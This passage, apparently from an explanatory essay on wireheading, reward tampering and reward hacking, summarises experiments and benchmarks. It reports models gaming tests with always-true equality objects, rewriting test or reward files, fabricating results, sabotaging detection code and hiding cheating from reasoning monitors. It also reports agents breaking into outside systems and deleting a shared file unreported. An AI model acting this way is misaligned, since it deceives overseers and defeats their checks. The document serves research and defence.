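Here ř is the inner reward, the number that an evaluator with the true objective assigns to the actual state of the world. The agent never sees ř, only the observed reward r. The delusion function d describes how the agent's interference changes ř into r. If the agent doesn't interfere, d(ř) = ř, so r equals ř. If the agent locks its reward sensor at some value, d returns that value whatever ř is.

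Everitt and Hutter describe a chess-playing agent whose judge gives it a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the agent rigs its sensor to report 1, it receives 1 even when it loses. Such distortions of the reward signal, called delusions, don't have to increase the reward. Their toy model, with rewards from −3 to 3, includes one delusion that reverses the sign of every reward and another that always returns −3.

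The cleaning robot example needs one more step, because the robot's reward comes from a dust counter rather than from someone who knows what its owners want. If p is the score that the dust rule gives when the counter works properly, then r = d(p). Suppose the owners value a shift at 10 if the floor stays clean, at 3 if the robot spends the shift dumping and re-collecting dust, and at 0 if it does nothing to the floor.

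| What the robot does | Value to the owners | Dust score p | Delusion function | Observed reward r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleans once and stops | 10 | 10 | d(p) = p | 10 |
| Dumps and re-collects the dust | 3 | 60 | d(p) = p | 60 |
| Writes to the register | 0 | 0 | d(p) = 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

When the robot dumps dust, the error is a mismatch between the owners' value and the dust score, but when it writes to the register, the error comes entirely from d.

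### Disagreement over the word

Researchers disagree on how wireheading relates to reward hacking. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat it as the kind of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measuring process. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* lists the two as separate failures and reserves "wireheading" for tampering with the reward signal alone, although one commenter would also use the word for tampering with the inputs or the reward function. Everitt and colleagues mostly avoid the word and prefer "reward tampering", which excludes gaming an intact reward function. They note that other writers have called similar problems wireheading.

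Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, says that an agent wireheads if it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" instead of pursuing the goal the channel is meant to measure. In Armstrong's example, an AI tasked with raising air pressure wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set its reward, or builds small domes around the world's barometers and pumps in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster but wouldn't count as wireheading, because it would act on the whole atmosphere and not just on the instruments.

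Armstrong accepts that this leaves no sharp boundary, since the domes could grow and merge until one of them covered the planet. A commenter replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the intermediate cases may be rare. A more serious difficulty is that the same behaviour can count as wireheading in one environment and not in another. Armstrong thinks the circling boat is probably not wireheading, because driving around and hitting targets is most of what there is to do in that game. Scoring by going in circles in a much richer game, such as the city-building game SimCity, might count, even though the agent would have left the scoring system alone in both games.

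A more useful distinction is whether the AI system alters the process that measures its reward. Reward tampering does, with wireheading as the extreme case, while reward hacking in the narrow sense leaves the process intact.

Reward hacking and wireheading need different remedies. Another commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that the distinction matters, since the remedy is always a reward function that matches the real goal. That remedy would work for the dumping robot. If the owners replaced the dust counter with a perfect judge of cleanliness, dumping would earn 3 and cleaning once would earn 10, so the robot would have no reason to dump. But writing to the register would still earn 1,000,000, because a constant function ignores its input. Africa and Ting also conclude that reward hacking calls for better specified rewards, and wireheading for systems in which agents cannot control their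 reward signals. Lenat's protected code was a remedy of the second kind.

Input tampering fits this division less neatly. Everitt and colleagues also count it as a variety of gaming, because the agent feeds misleading inputs to a reward function that is still intact. They show that a better reward function can prevent it in principle. If some fixed way of behaving reliably does the task, the reward could depend on everything the agent has observed and done, and be given only while the agent behaves that way. This is hardly practical, since anyone who could write such a function could program the behaviour directly. Even such a function wouldn't generally work against an agent that can replace it, because the old function can't reduce the agent's reward once a new one is in force.

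### Cases near the boundary

Covering a camera changes the reward function's input, but so does turning the camera, which a robot must do to look around as it works. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the variation that the designers intended. By this test, covering the lens is input tampering. They also point out that a camera with a picture in front of it still shows what is in front of it, but the image no longer has the same relation to what matters, such as whether the floor is clean. A robot that faces the wall all day is harder to classify, but it seems closer to reward hacking, because the owners could fix it with a better measure, such as rewarding the robot only for areas it has inspected.

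Human raters are part of the measuring process too, so an agent can tamper with them. A misleading answer that a rater approves by her usual standards is reward hacking. Threatening or bribing her is tampering, because it changes how she turns what she sees into a rating. Years of flattery might do the same by changing what she thinks a good answer is. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms affect their users' emotions in order to get more "likes". They count this as reward tampering by systems already in use if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' task is to offer useful content.

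A coding agent that writes a program containing only the expected answers exploits the tests without changing them. If the agent rewrites the test file and the training program runs that file, the agent has tampered with its reward function. If the training program runs a hidden copy instead, the edit doesn't raise the reward. If the agent is working for a customer and isn't being trained, there may be no reward signal to tamper with, but the test result still misleads the customer.

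*Confusion around the term reward hacking* mentions a subtler trick, in which a model outputs an object whose equality check always returns "true". The model doesn't change the test file, but the test runs the model's code when it compares the object with the correct answer. This is probably better classed as tampering, since the model has taken over a step in calculating its score. More or harder questions wouldn't help if every comparison still ran the model's code.

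The closest human parallel to Olds's rats is a person who takes a drug for pleasure. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* counts drugs that mimic dopamine as wireheading, along with virtual reality, which it classes as input tampering, and even meditation, which it classes as a change to one's reward function. The comparison with an AI system is loose because a brain has no single reward register, and even in the rats the effects varied considerably with electrode position. It is also unclear what objective the person has failed. Armstrong remarks that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder", since an agent whose real goal is a high reading does nothing wrong by producing one. A person who takes a drug has failed by her own standards if a daily habit loses her a job she cared about, but not if she only wanted a pleasant evening and got one.

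In the last case, Africa and Ting's set-up, a language model writes a response and then grades it between 0 and 1, and that grade is its reward. A nonsense summary that the model grades 1 therefore earns the maximum reward. This is wireheading because the model sets its own reward directly. It also resembles reward hacking, because the model alters no code and the training program works exactly as its developers built it.

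Africa and Ting call this wireheading, and it meets their formal test. An agent that is working on the task affects its reward only by changing the state of the world that the reward is supposed to track. Here, the model can raise its reward by giving itself a higher grade, without changing the quality of the summary. A better description of a good summary wouldn't prevent this, so the developers would have to base the reward on something other than the model's own grade.

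The rats were in much the same position. Olds and Milner had already connected the lever to the electrode, so the rats didn't need to rewire anything. An agent can wirehead without breaking into its reward system if its designers have put the reward under its control.

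## How training produces reward hacking

Training can turn a rare shortcut into a model's usual approach without anyone intending it. The model tries the shortcut, either by accident or after reasoning that it will pass. The scorer counts the attempt as a success, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The habit can then carry over to tasks where it was never rewarded.

### How a rare shortcut takes over

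Suppose a coding model trains on hard problems, and its honest attempts pass the tests 20% of the time. In 1% of attempts, it takes a shortcut that always passes without solving the problem. A simple form of reinforcement learning runs many attempts, keeps those that pass, and trains the model to produce more like them. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 use the shortcut and all pass, while 1,980 of the 9,900 honest attempts pass. Shortcuts therefore make up 100 of the 2,080 attempts the model learns from, or 4.8%.

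If the model reproduces that mix, it takes the shortcut in 4.8% of attempts in the next round. Each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 1/0.2 = 5, so they rise from 1:99 to 5:99, then to 25:99.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 36.1% | 16.0% |
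| 3 | 55.8% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 89.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 97.5% | 0.6% |

Over five rounds, the pass rate rose from 21% to 98%, so a developer who saw only that figure would think the model had improved. Meanwhile, the share of attempts that really solved the problem fell from 20% to less than 1%.

Policy-gradient training also pushes a model toward a shortcut that earns high reward. The overall push is weak at first, because there are few shortcut attempts to reinforce, and strongest when about half of all attempts use the shortcut. This is one reason reward hacking can seem to appear suddenly in a training run that looked fine.

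How fast the shortcut spreads depends on how often honest work passes. If honest work passed 90% of the time, each round would multiply the shortcut's odds by only 1.11, and the shortcut would need 44 rounds instead of three to reach half of all attempts. The calculation assumes a fixed pass rate for honest work, but in practice honest work improves with training. A model that improves quickly enough may never rely on the shortcut, but on very hard tasks the shortcut has much longer to spread before honest work passes often.

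### Finding the shortcut

Training can produce reward hacking only if the model tries the shortcut at least once. The circling boat had to find its lagoon by trial and error. A language model starts with a good deal of information about programs, tests and graders, so it can often infer where a shortcut is likely to be.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a model that had to build a small prediction system and report its accuracy. The model read the program that would check its submission and inferred that this program never ran the prediction system. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file. In its written reasoning, the model presented this as a sensible way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

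Thaman found that 72% of exploits by models that showed their reasoning came with an explicit rationale, often about efficiency. The other 28% are harder to interpret, because the model may have acted out of habit or for reasons it didn't write down.

Reward hacking can also start by accident, because training involves so many attempts. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a small model on 24,379 mathematics problems with eight attempts at each, or about 195,000 attempts in one pass through the data. A shortcut the model tried once in 10,000 attempts would turn up about 20 times.

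### What happens during training

A reward model that predicts human ratings has many small errors, and training can gradually exploit them without relying on any single trick. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* in 2022. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimised language models against the smaller models, and used the large one to check whether the answers had actually improved.

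The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the distance d that a language model had moved from its starting point, using the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When they simply generated many answers and picked the one that the small model scored highest, the improvement according to the large model followed

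R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the improvement reaches its peak of 1 at d = 2 and is back to 0 at d = 4. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with ln d in place of d inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more rating data allowed more improvement before the decline. Because another model stood in for the raters, the experiment can't say how soon real people would have stopped liking the answers, but it did show that the decline was regular enough to fit with a formula.

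When exploiting a single loophole always earns a reward, the change is more abrupt. Deng and colleagues planted a loophole in the prompts of their mathematics problems. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward neared 0.9 within about 50 training steps. The true reward, measured on problems without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the training data and reached 0 after two. By then the model had lost the ability, or at least the tendency, to solve problems it had once solved about half the time.

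Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found something similar in small grid games they had converted to text. Each game has an observed reward, which training uses, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to drive laps around a track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn points by stepping on and off the same arrow repeatedly. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters both learned to do that. Their observed reward settled at about 22, while their hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for driving laps.

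Before training, the same models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap between the two rewards, so training produced the gap. The observed reward also favoured laps only slightly. A much larger model that drove laps without any training on the game collected an observed reward of 24, compared with 22 for going back and forth. The smaller models found the back-and-forth movement first, and training then had no better behaviour to reinforce.

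Çağatan and Zhao tried to get the models to explore more by giving credit for individual steps as well as whole games, showing the models more of their own past moves, and adding a bonus for randomness. None of these changes helped, and a larger randomness bonus made the models' output incoherent. In another game, a prompt urging the model to explore delayed but did not prevent it from settling on an unsafe shortcut.

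Some of the reported failures in untrained models probably have a simpler cause, since the prompts didn't state the goal. When the experimenters told one large model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from about −9 to 22. It still scored well below the model that drove laps without being told to, so the missing instruction explains only part of the problem.

### What models do after training

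Developers rarely publish the details of their largest training runs, so much of the evidence about leading models comes from testing them after training. Thaman ran 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, and the instructions didn't mention cheating. One program recomputed the correct answers, and another searched the record of each run for six kinds of exploit. These include tampering with the scorer, so the benchmark's definition of "reward hacking" is broader than the narrow one.

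The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly from examples of good responses, whereas R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four groups of tasks. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% confidence intervals (0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%) are far apart.

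The comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges, because everything after pretraining differed. V3, unlike R1-Zero, had learned from examples of good responses, which may have discouraged cheating. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models showed the same pattern, with higher exploit rates in those that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no detected exploits on the standard tasks. Their training also included reinforcement learning, so it evidently doesn't have to produce a high rate of reward hacking.

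Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding new shortcuts, which raised the median length of a successful honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% in OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the increase for Sonnet alone could be due to chance. This fits the calculation above, in which a shortcut gains most where honest work often fails. But the models were no longer learning during the test, so their behaviour presumably came from a habit formed in earlier training or a judgement about which route was easier.

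Such a habit could persist even where the shortcut no longer works. *Coding or Cheating?* tested this with 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The experimenters removed the later project history, where an agent might find the official fix, and blocked internet access. Nearly all of the eight main models still searched for the fix in at least some runs. They usually began with honest work and started searching when it stalled. One model apparently remembered the official fix from its training data and tried to download it, then worked out a solution by analysing the code.

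*Coding or Cheating?* interprets the searching as a habit that models picked up in training environments where the answer was available. That seems plausible, but the experiment didn't compare the same model before and after such training. One model's reasoning mentioned that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the copy. A model could infer this without having been rewarded for it. Strong coding ability also doesn't seem to require the habit. The experimenters recorded only one type of suspicious behaviour from Claude Opus 4.8, their baseline, on a task where inspecting the installed software was probably part of the job.

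### Why the rates can't be compared

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published results from its cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while staying within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model broke a rule or went outside the scope of the task to reach its goal. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suggests that the details of training matter a good deal.

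The security startup Gray Swan found much larger differences. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives further rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

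| Test | Tasks | What counts | Range of rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thaman | Data and programming work with an honest solution | Six kinds of exploit | 0% to 13.9% |
| AISI | Finding hidden strings in simulated systems | Breaking a rule or leaving the task's scope, even without success | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Gray Swan | 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks | Fooling the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% |

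GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of AISI's runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% of Gray Swan's, but these figures don't show that OpenAI had almost solved the problem, because the tasks differed. AISI's models were trying to break into systems and could go wrong by attacking the wrong one. Gray Swan's agents did other work, with different opportunities to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This is clearly bad work, but it doesn't obviously fit any of Thaman's six kinds of exploit.

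An act that counts as reward hacking in one test may be impossible in another. AISI's models sometimes searched the internet for solutions, but Thaman's had no internet access. Task difficulty also affects the results, as the harder versions of Thaman's tasks showed. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. That figure describes the model's behaviour on those tasks, not its general rate of cheating.

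Detection methods differ too. AISI used a language model to look for cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds, because the model may have missed some cases. Thaman used fixed rules, then checked 100 runs by hand. Three of the 50 flagged runs were doubtful, and none of the 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit. *EvilGenie* found that an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, while extra hidden tests added little. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both people and AI judges can be unreliable. He instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. This makes the count more trustworthy, but only for the planted shortcuts.

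Comparisons within one test are more reliable. Gray Swan ran 20 models on the same scenarios, and the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for small details of the set-up to explain. It's less clear that the models would rank in the same order on other tasks.

### What else the model learns

A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may learn only some tricks for passing tests, or it may learn something broader, such as that instructions don't matter when there is a way around them.

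In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments that they knew it could exploit, and it learned to exploit them. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of quite different behaviour, misbehaving in ways that the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious requests, and it sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims while its reasoning described other ones. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

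Further training on ordinary conversations only partly fixed the problem. The model behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but was still misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation could easily have thought the problem was gone.

Changing a single line of the model's instructions during training, to say that the shortcuts were allowed, worked much better. Developers now call this "inoculation prompting". The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards and the shortcuts were the same, so the difference must have come from how the instructions framed them. A likely explanation is that a model becomes more like an agent that breaks rules when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it has permission, because it is then doing as it was told.

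The experiment shows that the wider effect can happen, but it doesn't measure how often. The researchers taught the model about reward hacks beforehand and chose environments with known weaknesses. Thaman, summarising the study, notes that the wider effects appeared in only some evaluations. The claim is also limited by the finding that a model with permission to reward hack can do so almost all the time without most of the wider misalignment.

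Thaman cites an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of harmless reward hacks. The models went on to reward hack in new settings, and some of them did unrelated harmful things. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 varied tasks and reports that training on minor cheating leads to cheating with serious consequences. Both studies trained models on examples, so the effect doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. These findings don't settle whether such models come to pursue reward for its own sake.

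Cheating can also spread between agents without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Some agents later moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had also been empty.

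The agents may partly have been following what looked like the local rules. A third of them cheated without seeing another agent do it, but in that condition the experimenter had told them that work which passed the visible tests would be accepted. A model could reasonably take that as permission to cheat. This is a weaker explanation for the agents that saw a cheat marked as rejected, since most of them copied it anyway. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

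### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to make the shortcut fail. In the earlier calculation, a checker that catches half of all shortcuts slows their growth but doesn't stop it, because shortcuts still pass 50% of the time and honest work passes only 20%. The checker has to catch more than 80% of shortcuts before training starts to favour honest work. On a harder task, where honest work passes 2% of the time, it has to catch more than 98%. Checks therefore need to be most reliable on the tasks the model is worst at, which are often the hardest to check.

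Thaman tested some fairly simple safeguards, such as protecting the files used for scoring, hiding files that the agent didn't need and checking each step of the work. Together they reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). This is encouraging, because many public benchmarks lack them. But the models had no chance to adapt to the safeguards. A long training run would give a model many thousands of attempts to find any remaining gaps, and Thaman expects the benefits to shrink as models find subtler exploits.

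Developers can also remove tasks that have no honest solution. Every successful attempt at such a task uses a shortcut, so the model learns only from shortcuts. These tasks can be hard to spot. *Coding or Cheating?* explains that developers look for tasks that a model solves on some attempts but not others, since a task that it always solves or always fails teaches it little. An impossible task would normally be filtered out because the model would always fail it. But once the model has found a shortcut, it passes some of the time, and the task looks like a useful hard problem.

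Impossible tasks can lead models to extreme behaviour even outside training. AISI once set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, so that it had no solution. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, also looking for answers to a test.

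Another approach is to limit how far training can change the model. Wang and colleagues give the usual formula, in which training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new model, original model).

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, and β sets its size. The penalty makes sense if shortcuts lie far from the model's normal behaviour, but it also holds back real improvement. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early. For the same amount of change from the original model, the large reward model scored answers no higher with the penalty than without it.

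Deng and colleagues restricted the direction in which a model's parameters could change, instead of the amount. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved. During reinforcement learning, they allowed changes only along those directions. After two passes through the data, the best version had a true reward of 0.529, while ordinary training ended at 0. Two other methods, which smooth the training process without fixing its direction, also ended at 0. The results are preliminary and come from one small model with one planted loophole. The method also needs clean examples of the task, which may be hard to get where developers most want to use reinforcement learning.

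Penalties for cheating work only as well as the detection behind them, and they can go wrong if they apply to what the model writes instead of what it does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding model whenever a second model found signs of cheating in the coding model's written reasoning. The penalty stopped some of the cheating, but the model also learned to cheat while leaving its intentions out of its reasoning, which made the penalty look more successful than it was to anyone judging by the reasoning alone.

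Penalizing a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can train it to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.2 on average, and the training program deducts 0.9 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns 0.1, less than honest work, but one that it doesn't mention still earns 1. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

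Even without such a penalty, a model's own account is unreliable evidence of whether it cheated. In AISI's tests, the models often didn't reason about the cheating action. When asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some considered beforehand whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognising the rules but making exceptions for itself. A developer who wants to penalise cheating therefore has to check what the model did. AISI still does this partly by reading the records by hand.

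## Evidence of AI systems tampering with their rewards and scores

The clearest cases of AI systems setting their own reward come from experiments in which the designers made this possible. Other evidence is harder to classify, partly because it isn't always clear that there was a reward to tamper with.

### A tile that sets the reward

In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built a small maze for an agent based on AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. A dispenser somewhere in the maze gives out reward. The agent assigns a probability to each possible dispenser location and plans by simulating what could happen over its next six steps. One tile replaces every later reward with the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle, roughly 10¹⁶.

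At first the agent searches for the dispenser. Once the special tile is within six steps, it heads straight there instead. After it arrives, every action brings the maximum reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another and does nothing useful.

This is wireheading in the strict sense, since the agent sets its own reward signal. The behaviour follows almost directly from the agent's design, because the agent takes whichever course of action has the highest predicted reward, and its predictions cover the tile. Aslanides remarks that wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational choice for an agent that wants to maximise reward. The demonstration shows that six steps of foresight are enough for a reward-seeking planner to wirehead, but not whether training would produce such a planner, since Aslanides wrote this one by hand.

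### Needs that the agent can reset

One possible safeguard is to cap the reward, so that an agent has little to gain by tampering. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, using agents with needs loosely modelled on drives such as hunger.

In the main game, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, with less for slower solutions. The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly until the agent relieves it. The agent's overall drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent receives a reward equal to the fall in its drive:

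r = D(before) − D(after).

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting value of the drive D minus its final value, because the intermediate values cancel. This total can't exceed 0.75.

Metoyer gave some of the agents a button that resets all three needs to zero. The first press, at the start of an episode, earns 0.75. If each need then grows back to 0.1, the drive rises to 0.03 and the agent loses 0.03, which a second press only restores. Pressing the button repeatedly therefore earns almost nothing extra. On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing once or twice and also reaching the goal, but at most 0.75 if it never reached the goal.

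So the reward gave the agents no reason to neglect the game, but most of them never learned it. Only 2 of the 80 agents trained with the button learned the game, compared with 71 of the 80 trained without it. In a second game, none of the 20 agents trained with the button learned to play, compared with all 20 trained without it.

Metoyer calls this wireheading, and the button does tamper with an input to the reward function, but the results don't show that the agents learned to tamper. Their choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four set-ups they pressed the button less often than chance (on 6% and 10% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent choosing among its seven actions at random). An agent acting at random would press about 91 times in 640 steps, probably enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the capped reward. The trained agents collected 93% to 96% of the cap.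 Metoyer suggests that the small, frequent rewards from the button drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but did not test this explanation. Metoyer cautiously summarises that the agents failed to learn the task and their behaviour stayed diffuse.

Metoyer's agents had almost the opposite problem from the agent in the maze with the special tile, which had a strong incentive to wirehead and needed no training to do it. Training with a button nearby left Metoyer's agents unable to reach the goal, even though they had no incentive to give up on it. Causal diagrams like those of Everitt and colleagues would show the maze agent's problem but not this one, because they describe an agent's incentives, not how well it learns.

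The button also made the need reward harmful to learning. In the main comparison, 11 of 20 agents learned the game from the goal reward alone. When the need reward was added, all 20 did, but when the need reward and the button were added together, only 1 did. A large enough penalty for pressing the button fixed this. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 agents learned the game, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did.

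Metoyer registered predictions before running the experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. Several of them concern "farming", in which an agent keeps dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve a need, like the robot that dumps its own dust. Farming is reward hacking. It appeared in the main game when needs grew quickly, but it didn't benefit the agent, because the other two needs kept growing in the meantime. Some predictions also concern a common training technique that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

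| What Metoyer predicted | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A formula combining need growth, discounting and reward size predicts how many agents farm | Only need growth had the predicted effect |
| Agents that can earn each reward only once per episode do not farm | All 10 counted as farming, because the rule for counting was too crude |
| Agents farm because the habit sets in before they find the goal | Agents that started near the goal farmed about as often (10 of 20, against 9 of 20) |
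| Larger need rewards lead to more farming, unless training rescales them | Without rescaling, no agent farmed at any reward size |
| Needs that grow back make agents learn faster | They gave no benefit beyond one-off rewards for steps such as getting the key |
| Rescaling makes repeated button-pressing more common | Every agent pressed repeatedly, with or without rescaling |
| At a cost of 0.1 per press, most agents keep pressing and fail the game | All 20 learned the game |
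| Farming persists in the second game | It appeared early in training and almost always died out |
| At least 20% of the agents that found the goal and later failed had partly learned the game first | 7 of 77 had (9%) |

These failed predictions weaken the explanations more than the main result. The last one matters most for describing the experiment, because it means that the agents mostly reached the goal by chance, usually early on, and never learned from it, rather than learning the game and then abandoning it for the button. The failed prediction about penalties is encouraging, since a small penalty for pressing the button worked much better than Metoyer expected. But these results come from two simple games and one learning algorithm, and a designer can penalize pressing a button only if she knows the button is there.

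### Language models that grade themselves

The language models in Africa and Ting's experiment could set the reward that actually trained them. The question was how much of a model's generosity to itself came from this power and how much from ordinary overconfidence. Africa and Ting compared three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward | Average grade minus actual score, on summaries |
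| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | No | Actual score | No grade given |
| Honest | Yes | Actual score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

The experiments used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The actual score for a summary measured how closely its wording matched a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

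Their mathematical argument predicts that a model will inflate its grades rather than do honest work. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.2 per round, while the model can always give itself 1. Replacing one round of honest work with a perfect grade gains at least 0.8 and doesn't reduce the rewards available later, because the model can still give itself a perfect grade in every future round. This holds however much the model values future rewards.

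On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition quickly climbed to about 0.95, while its actual score was only about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Models also gave their summaries much higher grades than they deserved in the Honest condition, where the grades had no effect on their reward. Subtracting the overgrading in the Honest condition (0.55) from the gap in the Selfgrade condition (0.92) leaves about 0.37 that seems to come from control over the reward.

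Quality fell because training adjusted the model's answer and its grade together, so it reinforced a poor summary with a grade of 1 as strongly as a good summary with the same grade.

Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed high grade is more tempting when a task is ambiguous. But a model's accuracy also limits how much it can inflate its score. A model that gets 80% of the reviews right can't overstate its score by more than 0.20, so a low figure may mean only that the model was good at the task. Mistral, for example, inflated its grades in the Selfgrade condition while still getting 75% of its arithmetic right.

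Among the language-model cases, this is the closest to wireheading, because the models actually received the rewards they gave themselves. But training would have reinforced writing a high number even if the models didn't know that the number was their reward.

### Editing the reward code

Tampering is harder when a model has to find the reward function and change it. Metoyer cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models trained on tasks they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward.

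The first training tasks rewarded a model for flattery, such as agreeing with a user's political views. Later tasks let it alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. In the final test, which was not part of the training, the model had access to a mock version of the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in 7 of these it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model that hadn't been trained on the earlier tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop flattering users made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

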